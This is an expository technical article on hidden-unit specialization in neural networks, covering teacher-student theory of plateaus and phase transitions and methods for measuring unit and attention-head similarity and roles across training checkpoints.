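# Measuring Specialization Order Parameters Inside Trained Neural Networks

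## What does the theory of specialization predict?

Specialization in an artificial neural network is the process by which units that start out interchangeable take on different parts of a task. In the 1990s, physicists developed a detailed theory of it for small networks that learn from artificial data. The theory predicts that at first all the units do roughly the same thing and the error stops falling, then the units specialize and the error falls again. Researchers have since looked for this sequence in image classifiers and language models. Nobody can solve the equations for those models, so the evidence has to come from measuring saved copies of them.

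The simplest network that shows the effect has two layers. Its input is a list of N numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each of its K hidden units has N weights, one per input number. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent, which takes one example or a small batch, computes how the error on it would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

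Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function a network computes. This property, called permutation symmetry, also holds for attention heads in the same layer of a language model, which work in parallel to carry information from one word to another. The architecture therefore doesn't determine which unit does which job, so something has to break the symmetry during training.

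### Overlaps in place of weights

To tell exactly when a unit has specialized, one needs to know which roles it could take. Nobody knows these roles for photographs or text. The teacher-student model avoids this problem by using an artificial task, in which a teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs and a student network trains on those labels. The roles are the teacher's hidden units.

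In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved this model for a network known as the soft committee machine, in which every hidden unit feeds the output with the same fixed strength and only the first layer learns. For an input ξ the student's output is

g(J₁·ξ) + g(J₂·ξ) + … + g(J_K·ξ),

where J_i is the weight vector of student unit i and g(x) = erf(x/√2) is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The teacher has the same form, with M units and weight vectors B₁ to B_M. The error is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over all possible inputs.

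Saad and Solla described the student with two tables of numbers. The student-student overlap, Q_ik = J_i·J_k, measures how similar two student units are; when i = k, it is the squared length of that unit's weight vector. The student-teacher overlap, R_in = J_i·B_n, measures how far student unit i has aligned with teacher unit n. Physicists call such summary numbers order parameters, as they do the few quantities that describe a magnet or a liquid without listing its atoms.

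For large N, two students with the same Q and R have the same error, however much their individual weights differ. This is because the error depends on an input only through the sums J_i·ξ and B_n·ξ. Each sum adds N independent random terms, so together the sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution with zero mean, which is determined by its covariances. Saad and Solla show in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* that these covariances are Q, R and the teacher's own fixed overlaps.

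The same reasoning applies to the training steps. In this setting every example is new, and when N is large, each one changes the overlaps by only about 1/N. The randomness therefore averages out, and Q and R follow ordinary differential equations in which time is the number of examples divided by N. For two student units, two teacher units and 1,000 inputs, seven overlaps replace 2,000 weights.

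### One training run, in order

In the run that Saad and Solla plotted, the student and teacher each have three units, and the teacher vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The student vectors start with random lengths and with overlaps close to zero, among themselves and with the teacher vectors, as random vectors would in high dimension, where almost any two are nearly perpendicular.

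The three student units then converge. Each training step changes a unit's weights in proportion to the product of the input, the output error, and the slope of the activation function at that unit's weighted sum. Only the slope differs between units, and it differs very little while the weights are small, so all the units get nearly the same update. The update points toward the sum of the teacher's vectors, which is the single direction that best predicts the label. All three student units end up aligned with that direction, each with the same overlap with every teacher unit.

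The error now plateaus. No student unit has specialized in a particular teacher unit, and moving further along the common direction does not reduce the error. Saad and Solla call this arrangement the symmetric subspace. It is unstable because if one student unit begins with a slightly larger overlap with some teacher unit, the difference grows exponentially. The time to escape the plateau depends on the learning rate and on how uneven the initial overlaps were.

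During the escape, each student's overlap with one teacher unit grows and its overlaps with the others shrink. In the end, every student matches one teacher unit and the error goes to zero. The students can match the teacher units in any order because the numbering of the students is arbitrary.

The student-student overlap between different units starts near zero, rises to 0.2 on the three-unit plateau, and returns to zero. The units' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular both before and after training, so only checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the middle of training can show that the units were once alike.

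How similar the student units become on the plateau depends on the learning rate. At Saad and Solla's learning rate of 0.1, the overlaps between different units matched the theory's value of 0.2, but the squared lengths stayed larger. Each student unit's vector kept a component outside the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, and these leftover components were typically uncorrelated between units. The units therefore shared a direction but were not identical. The leftover components shrink as the learning rate decreases.

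### Two units, worked through

Suppose there are two students and two perpendicular teacher vectors, B₁ and B₂, of length one, and the learning rate is very small. On the plateau, both students equal the same vector, a(B₁ + B₂). Saad and Solla's general formulas for K units put each student's squared length and the overlap between students at 1/(2K − 1), and the student-teacher overlap at 1/√(K(2K − 1)). For K = 2, these are 1/3 and 1/√6. The student-teacher overlap equals a, so a is about 0.41. The two results agree, since a(B₁ + B₂) has squared length 2a², which is 1/3. This value of a also gives the lowest error possible while the two students stay identical.

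The error formula is a sum of arcsines, one for each pair of units. On this plateau, every pair that includes a student contributes arcsin(1/4), so the error is 1/3 − (4/π) arcsin(1/4), or 0.0116. If the student's weights are all zero, only the teacher's terms remain and the error is 1/3. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) find the same overlaps in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, but their error is half as large, 0.0058, because they divide the outputs by √2.

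In this example, the student removes more than 96 percent of the zero student's error before either unit specializes, so specialization causes only the later, smaller drop in the loss. Before that drop, the two units are fully redundant, because one unit with a doubled output would do just as well as both together.

Suppose that at the start of the escape, each student's overlap with one teacher unit rises by 0.1 and its overlap with the other falls by 0.1. In the table, R is a student's overlap with the teacher unit it is coming to match, and S is its overlap with the other one.

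| State of the student | R | S | Squared length | Student-student overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Plateau | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0116 |
| Early in the escape | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.0104 |
| Fully specialized | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

R and S are already far apart in the third row, while the student-student overlap has barely changed and the error has fallen by about a tenth. The overlap changes later because it equals 2RS. If R and S start equal, and R rises by r while S falls by r, their product changes only by r². In Saad and Solla's three-unit run, R and S also separate first, and the students' lengths and mutual overlaps separate later. A measure of roles should therefore detect specialization earlier than a measure of similarity between units.

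### Data in place of time

A separate branch of the theory describes where training settles, not the course it takes. It assumes noisy training on a fixed set of P examples, continued until the starting point no longer matters. The network is then most likely to be in states with low training error, and a formal temperature sets how much the noise weakens that preference. Low error trades off against the number of weight settings that produce a given kind of state. Physicists combine the two in one quantity, the free energy, and look for its minimum. The control parameter in this branch is the amount of data.

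The theory again describes the network by the overlaps between student and teacher units. Each student unit has overlap R with its own teacher unit and S with each of the others, and the difference Δ = R − S measures specialization. When Δ is zero, each student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit, so none has specialized.

*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) works this out in the high-temperature limit, where the noise is strong, the data set is correspondingly huge and the mathematics becomes manageable. It measures the amount of data by α, the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. With two erf units, Δ stays at zero until α reaches about 23.7, then grows as the square root of the distance from that threshold. The transition is continuous, with a kink but no jump in the error curve.

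With three or more erf units, the transition is discontinuous. For five units, a specialized state with much lower error first becomes possible at α ≈ 44.3 and becomes the favoured state at 46.6. The unspecialized state remains locally stable up to about 62.8, so a network can stay in it for a long time despite having more than enough data to do better. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, later found that beyond that point a different poor state, with R smaller than S, replaces it and persists however much data one adds.

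Biehl and colleagues attribute the special status of two units to symmetry. With two student units and two teacher units, exchanging R and S only relabels the student units, so the free energy can't change. With three or more, a state where R is below S is a different arrangement, in which each student unit is less aligned with one teacher unit than with the others.

They also simulated the noisy training directly, with 50 inputs, and collected the student-teacher overlaps. For four units in the specialized state, there should be three overlaps of type S for every one of type R, and the simulations produced this ratio.

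Biehl and colleagues argue that these transitions are the counterparts of the plateaus in ordinary training and come from the same symmetry. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik tested this in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*. They trained ten-unit students by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed data set and recorded the errors wherever a run stalled. At small learning rates, runs stalled close to the predicted specialized and unspecialized states. At large learning rates, they settled in states with strongly correlated units, which the equilibrium theory does not single out.

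Modern networks rarely use S-shaped units and usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones. Oostwal and colleagues repeated the high-temperature calculation for ReLU and found a continuous transition for every number of units, at α ≈ 6.1 for two units and 6.2 for ten, approaching 2π as the number becomes very large. The units have the same symmetry as before, so symmetry alone can't cause a jump.

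In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) extended the result to any temperature, for networks with many hidden units and far more inputs than hidden units. The transition stays continuous, and Δ again grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. Without temperature scaling, the threshold is 2π/β + (π − 2)/2 examples per weight, where β is the inverse of the temperature. At zero temperature, this is about 0.57. The result applies to equilibrium and does not describe how training reaches it. Still, for ReLU, a widely used activation function, a gradual onset of roles is as consistent with the theory as a sudden one.

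In ReLU networks, Oostwal and colleagues also found a rival state in which a student unit points away from its teacher unit, while the remaining units together supply the missing linear part. Its error is nearly equal to that of the properly matched state, and identical in the limit of many units. A unit with a strongly negative overlap can therefore also be specialized, and a low error does not distinguish the two states.

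### Where the simple picture bends

The rise and fall of the student-student overlap is less universal than the separation of roles. In Oostwal and colleagues' equilibrium calculations for ReLU, the overlap peaks at the transition and then declines, but its values are tiny and scale as the inverse square of the number of units. For S-shaped units with a discontinuous transition, the overlap is slightly negative both before the transition and in the specialized state. This is probably because these calculations hold every weight vector at a fixed length. Saad and Solla's student vectors could shrink until they fitted the common direction. Vectors of fixed length are too long to do this, so each has an additional component, and these components must cancel in the sum.

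The predictions also depend on width. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) treats networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is closer to practice than two or three units. Early in training, the student network learns the linear part of the teacher's function and then, for most activation functions, the quadratic part. By that point its weights match the teacher's up to a rotation that mixes all the units together. Each student unit has a small overlap with a great many teacher units, and the student units have not collapsed onto one direction. Specialization then shows in the distribution of overlaps, which starts as a bell curve and later gains a few large outliers as individual student units align with individual teacher units. Units in these networks still lack distinct roles in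 the middle of training, but the overlap between student units does not show the temporary rise seen in narrow networks.

Units also don't have to specialize all at once. In the standard calculation, every teacher unit is equally important. Saad and Solla found that when some teacher units matter more than others, there is a sequence of escapes, starting with the most important unit. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) describes the same split in equilibrium for wider and deeper networks, where equal output weights give one collective transition and unequal weights give a series of separate events. Real tasks surely contain features of very unequal importance, so training on them should produce many small escapes, whose plateaus may blur into a smooth loss curve.

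A different problem arises when the student has more units than the teacher. In Saad and Solla's original setting, the surplus units fade to zero. Richert and colleagues rescaled the output so that all units keep learning. Four student units learning from two teacher units then left the plateau in pairs, one pair for each teacher unit. Units matched to the same teacher unit stay alike permanently. An average over all pairs of student units would mix these duplicates with units that have specialized differently, so it need not return to zero.

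Hidden units can become different from one another (differentiation) without lining up with different parts of the target (specialization), so falling similarity between units does not by itself show specialization. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes an example in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that learns the statistics of its inputs without labels. A student with two hidden units and a teacher with two similar patterns have three phases. In one, both units learn what the patterns have in common. In another, the units differ from each other, but each overlaps equally with both patterns. Only in the remaining phase does each unit match its own pattern.

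Most of this theory assumes that inputs have no structure, but images and text do. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, instead used inputs confined to a lower-dimensional surface, trained both layers, and still found specialization. A similar plateau occurs in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. In the model from *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026), the student stalls at a symmetric point when several solutions are equally good, but learns without stalling when there is only one.

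### Signs to look for

For a real network, where the teacher's units are unknown, the theory comes down to four signs that one can check across checkpoints.

1. **Similarity between units rises and then falls.** The peak should coincide with the plateau. This is the sign most tied to narrow networks with small or freely shrinking weights, so its absence in a wide model is weak evidence against the theory.
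2. **Roles are undifferentiated on the plateau.** Each unit should score about the same on every role. Units that already have clear and separate jobs while the loss is flat would count against the theory.
3. **Roles separate as the loss drops.** The separation should begin slightly before the drop, and ahead of any fall in similarity between units. With features of unequal importance it should come in several steps.
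4. **Which unit takes which role depends on the random seed.** A second run from different initial weights should produce the same set of roles in different units. If the same unit took the same role every time, something other than a broken permutation symmetry would have to be assigning it.

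## How can specialization be measured in a network without a teacher?

Computing the student-student overlap Q requires only the trained network's weights. The student-teacher overlap R, which changes first when units leave the plateau, also requires the teacher's weights, but a network trained on photographs or web text has no teacher. So researchers replace R with a role score, which measures how well one unit or attention head performs a function they have chosen.

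Supplying a teacher makes it possible to measure R again. In *Luck Matters*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019) took a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept its weights fixed and trained a student with ten times as many units per layer to reproduce its outputs. For every teacher unit, they found the student unit with the most similar activity, then averaged these best correlations. An average near 1 means that almost every teacher unit has a counterpart. With artificial inputs and a random teacher, the average moved toward 1 in the layers closest to the input. With CIFAR-10 the match was less clear, and they suspect that the limited number of images is the cause. The method is also limited because the roles it finds are those of one particular trained network, and because copying a network's outputs is not the ordinary training that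 the theory is meant to explain.

### Comparing weights

The simplest substitute for Q is the cosine between two units' weight vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the cosine is 1 on the plateau, 0.89 early in the escape and 0 at the end.

A cosine between two units has to be compared with the cosine expected for unrelated units. If one of two random vectors is taken as the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) works this out for 384 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.051. The standard deviation is 0.125 for 64 dimensions and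 0.016 for 4,096. The angle is close to normally distributed when d is large, a result that *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces back to Borel. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable between units with 64 weights, but more than six standard deviations from zero between units with 4,096.

Another common measure is the normalized distance, 2‖w_i − w_j‖²/(‖w_i‖² + ‖w_j‖²). For vectors of equal length it equals 2(1 − cosine), so it is 0 for identical units, about 2 for unrelated ones and 4 for opposite ones. Unlike the cosine, it also depends on the vectors' relative lengths. If two vectors point the same way but one is twice as long, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0.4.

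Whether length should count depends on the activation function. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the network's output, so the distance can separate two units that have the same effect. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) used this distance on image classifiers and replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative without this symmetry. They joined each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and called two units identical if their vectors differed by no more than 10 percent of their length. For vectors of equal length, that requires a cosine of at least 0.995.

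Averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of units can hide redundancy. Suppose a layer of 512 units consists of 256 identical pairs, and units from different pairs are perpendicular. Half of the units are redundant, yet the mean cosine is only 1/511, or about 0.002. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using hierarchical clustering, which finds groups of similar units by merging the most similar ones step by step.

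Another option is to record the cosine between each unit and its closest neighbour, but this needs a baseline, because the best of many random matches will be above zero. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derived the distribution of the most extreme angles among many random vectors in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. For a unit with 64 weights, the closest of 1,000 random neighbours typically has a cosine of nearly 0.4. With 4,096 weights, it is about 0.05. The best-match average of Tian and colleagues also needs a baseline, since a student with more units will have better matches by chance.

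### Comparing activity

In Saad and Solla's model, the overlap between two units' weights equals the covariance of their weighted input sums only because the inputs are independent random numbers of equal variance. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so weight overlap and covariance of activity differ in an image classifier. In the theory, the network's error depends on the covariance, so similarity of activity corresponds more closely to Q than weight overlap does.

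To measure the correlation between two units, one runs the network on a set of inputs and records each unit's activations. Subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts the units on the same scale. The correlation is the average product of the two units' scaled values, and it is 1 if their activations always rise and fall together in proportion.

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, note that two units in a fully connected layer have identical activity if their incoming weights and biases are identical. They call two features identical only if they agree on every possible input. It is easier for units to agree on just the inputs a network actually receives. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give the example of a unit that has no connection to a certain pixel but can still recover its brightness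 from correlated pixels nearby. Two units with very different weights can thus have the same activity on all real images. Activation correlation will detect this redundancy, which weight similarity will miss.

Pairwise measures of either kind also miss a unit that duplicates a combination of others. If one unit's output is the sum of two uncorrelated units' outputs with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.71, even though the unit is redundant. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of redundancy by predicting one head's activations from those of several others. The predictability is negligible in an untrained model, so the baseline for this measure is close to zero.

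### Counting effective dimensions

The participation ratio turns a whole table of covariances into one number. A covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are the variances along its principal directions. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

*Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) explains that this measure is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of directions when all have the same variance. For a layer of K units, it therefore ranges from 1, if the units' activity is identical, to K, if their activity is uncorrelated and has equal variance.

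Scaling all units to the same variance reduces the formula to K/(1 + (K − 1)m), where m is the mean squared correlation between pairs. Eight units in two groups of four, identical within a group and uncorrelated across groups, have a participation ratio of 2 and a mean correlation of 0.43. Eight units that all correlate at 0.43 with one another have the same mean correlation but a ratio of 3.5, so the participation ratio can help detect clusters that don't show up in the mean correlation.

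The ratio also gives a baseline for correlations between units' activations. For linear units with random weights, the correlation has a standard deviation of about one divided by the square root of the inputs' participation ratio. If the units have 4,096 inputs that effectively vary along only 50 directions, the activations of unrelated units will typically correlate at ±0.14, far above the 0.016 expected for their weights. Comparing a trained network with its untrained checkpoint on the same inputs corrects for most of this baseline correlation.

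Without the scaling step, a low ratio does not necessarily mean that units are alike. If one of eight uncorrelated units has ten times the variance of the others, the ratio drops from 8 to 2.7. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, applies the ratio, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to the covariance of attention heads. At random initialization it is 0.86, equivalent to about seven of the eight heads. Any later fall could come from heads becoming more alike or from a few heads varying more than the rest.

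*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimates from limited data are also biased. With 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal variance and 1,000 inputs, the expected ratio would be around 500, although the true value is 1,000. Measurement noise instead raises the ratio, because it adds variance in every direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the noise variance differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so noise can distort even comparisons between models. Its remedy is to split the data into two halves and compute covariances between them, so that independent noise cancels on average.

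### Comparing attention heads

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention heads move information between these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each head by four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K convert the vectors x_i and x_j of two tokens into shorter vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries. The inner product of the two short vectors is the attention score, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the table of these weights is the attention pattern. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what the head reads from the tokens it attends to and what it writes.

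The four matrices affect the result only through two products. W_Qᵀ W_K determines where a head looks, and W_O W_V determines what it passes on. Flipping the sign of every entry in both W_Q and W_K leaves the head working exactly as before, but the cosine between the old and new query matrices is −1. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that, more generally, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the keys, and do the same with values and outputs. Each matrix alone is therefore defined only up to a change of basis. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that a measurement from one of the four matrices describes the representation and not the head.

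Every head starts from its own random weights, so two heads could converge on the same function in different bases, and comparing their query matrices would not reveal the match. Comparing vectors inside the heads doesn't help either. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that both the cosine between such vectors and its random baseline depend on the basis.

Heads can be safely compared by their query-key products. If the entries of both heads' query and key matrices are random, the cosine between the two products has a standard deviation of about 1/d, where d is the length of the token vectors. At d = 4,096 this is 0.00024, so even a cosine of 0.01 would be very unlikely by chance. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) uses query-key products to measure the diversity of heads in a model with 2.5 billion parameters. With standard attention, the heads reached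 94 percent of the maximum effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions they occupy. The individual key matrices would have suggested much more redundancy, because they concentrated on a small number of directions.

Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. A head then has a different query-key product for each distance between tokens, so comparing only the product at distance zero ignores how the head uses position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that, with this encoding, the only permitted changes of basis are rotations and rescalings within pairs of dimensions. These still include the sign flip, so comparing single matrices remains unreliable.

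Another approach compares the heads' attention patterns instead of their weights. Verma flattens each head's pattern into a long vector and averages the cosine over all pairs of heads in a layer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) averages over prompts and then over the other heads, which gives each head its own redundancy score. Identical heads have a cosine of 1, but even unrelated heads have a cosine above 0, because attention weights are never negative and any position that both heads attend to raises the value.

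The most important shared habit is the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention whatever the text says. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, illustrate the problem with three heads that divide their attention between a sink and two other tokens:

- Head p: 0.90, 0.08, 0.02
- Head q: 0.70, 0.24, 0.06
- Head r: 0.90, 0.02, 0.08

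Outside the sink, p and q have the same four-to-one preference, and r has the reverse. With the sink included, however, the cosine is higher between p and r (0.996) than between p and q (0.969). Without the sink, it is 0.47 between p and r and 1 between p and q. When every head gives the sink at least 80 percent of its attention, all cosines exceed 0.94. In ten pretrained models, between 17 and 47 percent of judgments about which of two heads is closer to a third changed when Papamichalis and Ruane left out the sink.

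A growing sink can make heads look more alike even if they treat the other tokens as they did before. If p and r gave the sink only half of their attention and kept their preferences among the other tokens, their cosine would be 0.79. If the sink's share grew to 90 percent, the cosine would rise to 0.996. Papamichalis and Ruane found a related effect in the entropy of attention, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention and usually falls during training. Factors other than narrower attention to the remaining tokens accounted for 95 percent of the fall in a model with a billion parameters and 30 percent in one with 70 million.

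Removing the sink is not always right either. When the heads that seemed most redundant were pruned, ignoring the sink worked far better in the Llama models, which have strong sinks, but worse in several models with weak ones. Reporting the measurement both with and without the sink seems safest.

| Measure | Identical units | Unrelated units |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weights | 1 | 0, give or take 1/√d |
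| Normalized distance | 0 | About 2 |
| Activation correlation | 1 | Near 0, with a spread that depends on the inputs |
| Cosine of attention patterns | 1 | Above 0, and close to 1 with a strong sink |
| Participation ratio of K units | 1 | Up to K |

### Scoring roles

To find out what a unit does, which none of these measures show, researchers choose a function and test every unit for it. In image classifiers, the class selectivity index measures how strongly a unit prefers one class. In language models, an attachment score measures how often a head links grammatically related words, and an induction score measures how strongly a head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. Testing units for several functions produces a table of units against functions, with the same layout as R.

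The table is less informative than R in two ways. Unlike the overlaps in Saad and Solla's model, it does not determine the network's error. It also covers only the roles that somebody thought to include. If units specialize in something else, the scores stay flat and the network looks unspecialized.

Most role scores require running the model, but Bento proposes a measure that needs only the weights. It measures how much a head's query-key product changes with the distance between tokens, relative to the size of the product. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with high induction scores tended to have low values, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. Bento describes this as a measure of capacity, since a head with a high value can use position but may not. A low value also doesn't prove that a head has an induction role, so behavioural tests are still needed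 after the measure has narrowed the search.

A high role score doesn't prove that the network depends on the unit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers disabled heads one at a time. Some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, and some with obscure patterns were critical. Disabling units is thus a useful check, but it can miss redundant ones. If two heads do the same essential job, removing either one may barely affect performance, so researchers have to remove them together or test again after every removal.

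### Telling differentiation from specialization

Units can become different for reasons unrelated to the task. Verma trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around, and ran a control with random labels, so there was no rule to learn. In the control, the standard deviation of the heads' entropies, which is zero for identical heads, still peaked at 0.087 on average over 15 runs. A rise in this spread is therefore evidence only that the heads have become different. The refined local learning coefficient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in one head's weights, has the same limitation. Heads with different values differ, but the values don't identify what each head does.

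Telling the two apart requires a measure of similarity and a set of role scores, both from the same checkpoints. Once the role scores are on a common scale, the counterpart of the theory's Δ = R − S is a unit's score on its best role minus its average score on the others. Even an untrained network has some gap, because one score is always the highest, so the untrained value is the baseline.

If likeness falls while the gap stays at its baseline, the units have differentiated without specializing in any of the tested roles. At least one solvable model of attention has such a phase. If the gap grows, the units are specializing, whether or not likeness has fallen yet. Units that stay nearly identical while the gap is large share a role, as surplus student units can.

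### Following a measure through training

Researchers often find the heads that perform a role in the finished model and then plot those heads' scores at earlier checkpoints, which biases the curve. Suppose 144 heads have scores that are pure noise, drawn independently at each checkpoint. The head that scores highest at the end will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean there and average at earlier checkpoints, so its curve will show a sudden late rise. Choosing heads on one half of the test data and plotting their scores on the other half removes this effect of noise. But the curve will still miss any other head that performed the role earlier in training, so researchers should also plot the highest score across all heads at each checkpoint.

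*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks a head selected this way through the training of a 160-million-parameter model. The head's attention to the second mention of a repeated item was 0.021 at step 1,000, 0.009 at step 2,000, and 0.849 at step 3,000. It fell to 0.692 at step 5,000 and ended at 0.934. The rise between steps 2,000 and 3,000 is far too large to be noise, but these checkpoints can't show whether it took ten steps or a thousand. Only two checkpoints were available for a billion-parameter model, and the paper rightly treats them only as a comparison of endpoints.

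Some scores appear to change abruptly because of how they are calculated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that accuracy can jump even when a model improves steadily, because an answer counts as wrong until the correct option overtakes the others. Counting the heads whose score exceeds a cutoff has the same effect. Softmax has a similar effect on attention weights. If 999 of 1,000 tokens have equal scores, the remaining token gets less than 10 percent of the attention until its score is 4.7 above the others, and more than 90 percent once the lead passes 9.1. If the lead grew at a constant rate from zero, the attention weight would stay low for a long time and then climb steeply. Plotting the scores before softmax avoids this effect.

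An apparent transition is also more credible if several continuous measures change together, because it is then unlikely to be an artifact of one metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistics of a small model's output, including the average length of correctly spelled words, shifted in the same stretch of training in all five runs. These statistics describe only the generated text, so they can't show whether units inside the model changed roles at that time.

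Many small drops in the loss can add up to a smooth curve, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends measuring individual capabilities at every checkpoint. To test whether roles separate as the loss drops, one should therefore measure the loss on examples where a given role matters, such as repeated text for induction heads.

The same work advises comparing random seeds, but averaging across them can be misleading. If the seed decides which head takes which role, as the theory predicts, averaging by head number mixes heads with different roles. If the loss drops sharply at different times in different runs, averaging the loss curves makes the drop look gradual. Matching heads by their role scores before averaging preserves the roles, and aligning the runs at the moment of the drop keeps it sharp.

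## Why do real networks have no exactly symmetric phase, and often no plateau?

The predicted plateau depends on a symmetry between hidden units. But "symmetric" can mean three things, and a network with random initial weights is exactly symmetric in only one of these senses.

### Three meanings of "symmetric"

In the strictest sense, two units are symmetric if they have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They then compute the same thing, so every training example changes them in the same way and they stay identical. Networks start like this only if researchers set them up that way, as in the experiments described in the next section. With random initialization, the units' weight vectors start nearly perpendicular.

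A weaker requirement is that each student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit, even if the students' weights differ. This is the symmetry that matters for the plateau, because the equations for Q and R contain only overlaps. If the student and teacher vectors have length one and random directions, each student-teacher overlap has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√N, so the overlaps start out nearly but not exactly equal.

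In the weakest sense, a network is symmetric if all its units draw their initial weights from the same distribution, so that none is more likely than another to end up with a given role. This holds exactly for random initialization, but only on average over many draws. In any particular network, one unit starts slightly closer to a given teacher unit than the others do.

The equilibrium theory uses "symmetric" to describe typical networks after training. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) describes a symmetric phase in which swapping the hidden units of a typical student gives an equivalent student, but the units' weights need not be identical.

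Yoshida and Okada (2019), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, point out that exactly equal overlaps would never become unequal. If the student vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and all their overlaps with the teacher are zero, the equations keep the students equivalent forever. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* similarly finds that a convolutional student whose symmetry is a reflection of its filter stays stuck on the plateau if it starts perfectly balanced.

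These equations describe an infinitely large network. In a finite one, each example also pushes the overlaps by a random amount of order 1/N. Over N examples, these pushes add up to about 1/√N, as large as the differences that random initialization produces. Training noise can therefore separate units with equal overlaps, unless their weights are identical, because then they receive the same pushes.

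*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for smooth, bounded activation functions, the expected distance between the real overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most a constant divided by √N over any fixed stretch of training. This bound is compatible with escape from a balanced start, because the escape time grows with N and, for large enough N, exceeds any fixed stretch.

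### How long the plateau lasts

Let δ be the difference between a student's overlaps with two teacher units. Near the symmetric point, δ grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dδ/dt = δ/τ, so δ(t) = δ₀ · exp(t/τ).

Time t is the number of examples divided by N, and τ is the time in which the difference grows by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose the units count as specialized once δ reaches some value ε. Setting δ(t) = ε and δ₀ = 1/√N gives

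t = τ · ln(ε/δ₀) = τ · ln(ε√N).

The table uses ε = 0.5. Its first row has 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. The times are approximate because the growth is not strictly exponential up to ε.

| Inputs N | Typical δ₀ | Typical escape time | Fastest 5% of seeds | Slowest 5% of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.036 | 2.6τ | under 2.0τ | over 5.4τ |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 3.9τ | under 3.2τ | over 6.7τ |
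| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 6.2τ | under 5.5τ | over 9.0τ |

The plateau would last forever only if δ₀ were zero. Its length grows with the logarithm of N, so when time is measured in examples per input, the plateau for a network with a million inputs is little more than twice as long as for one with 784.

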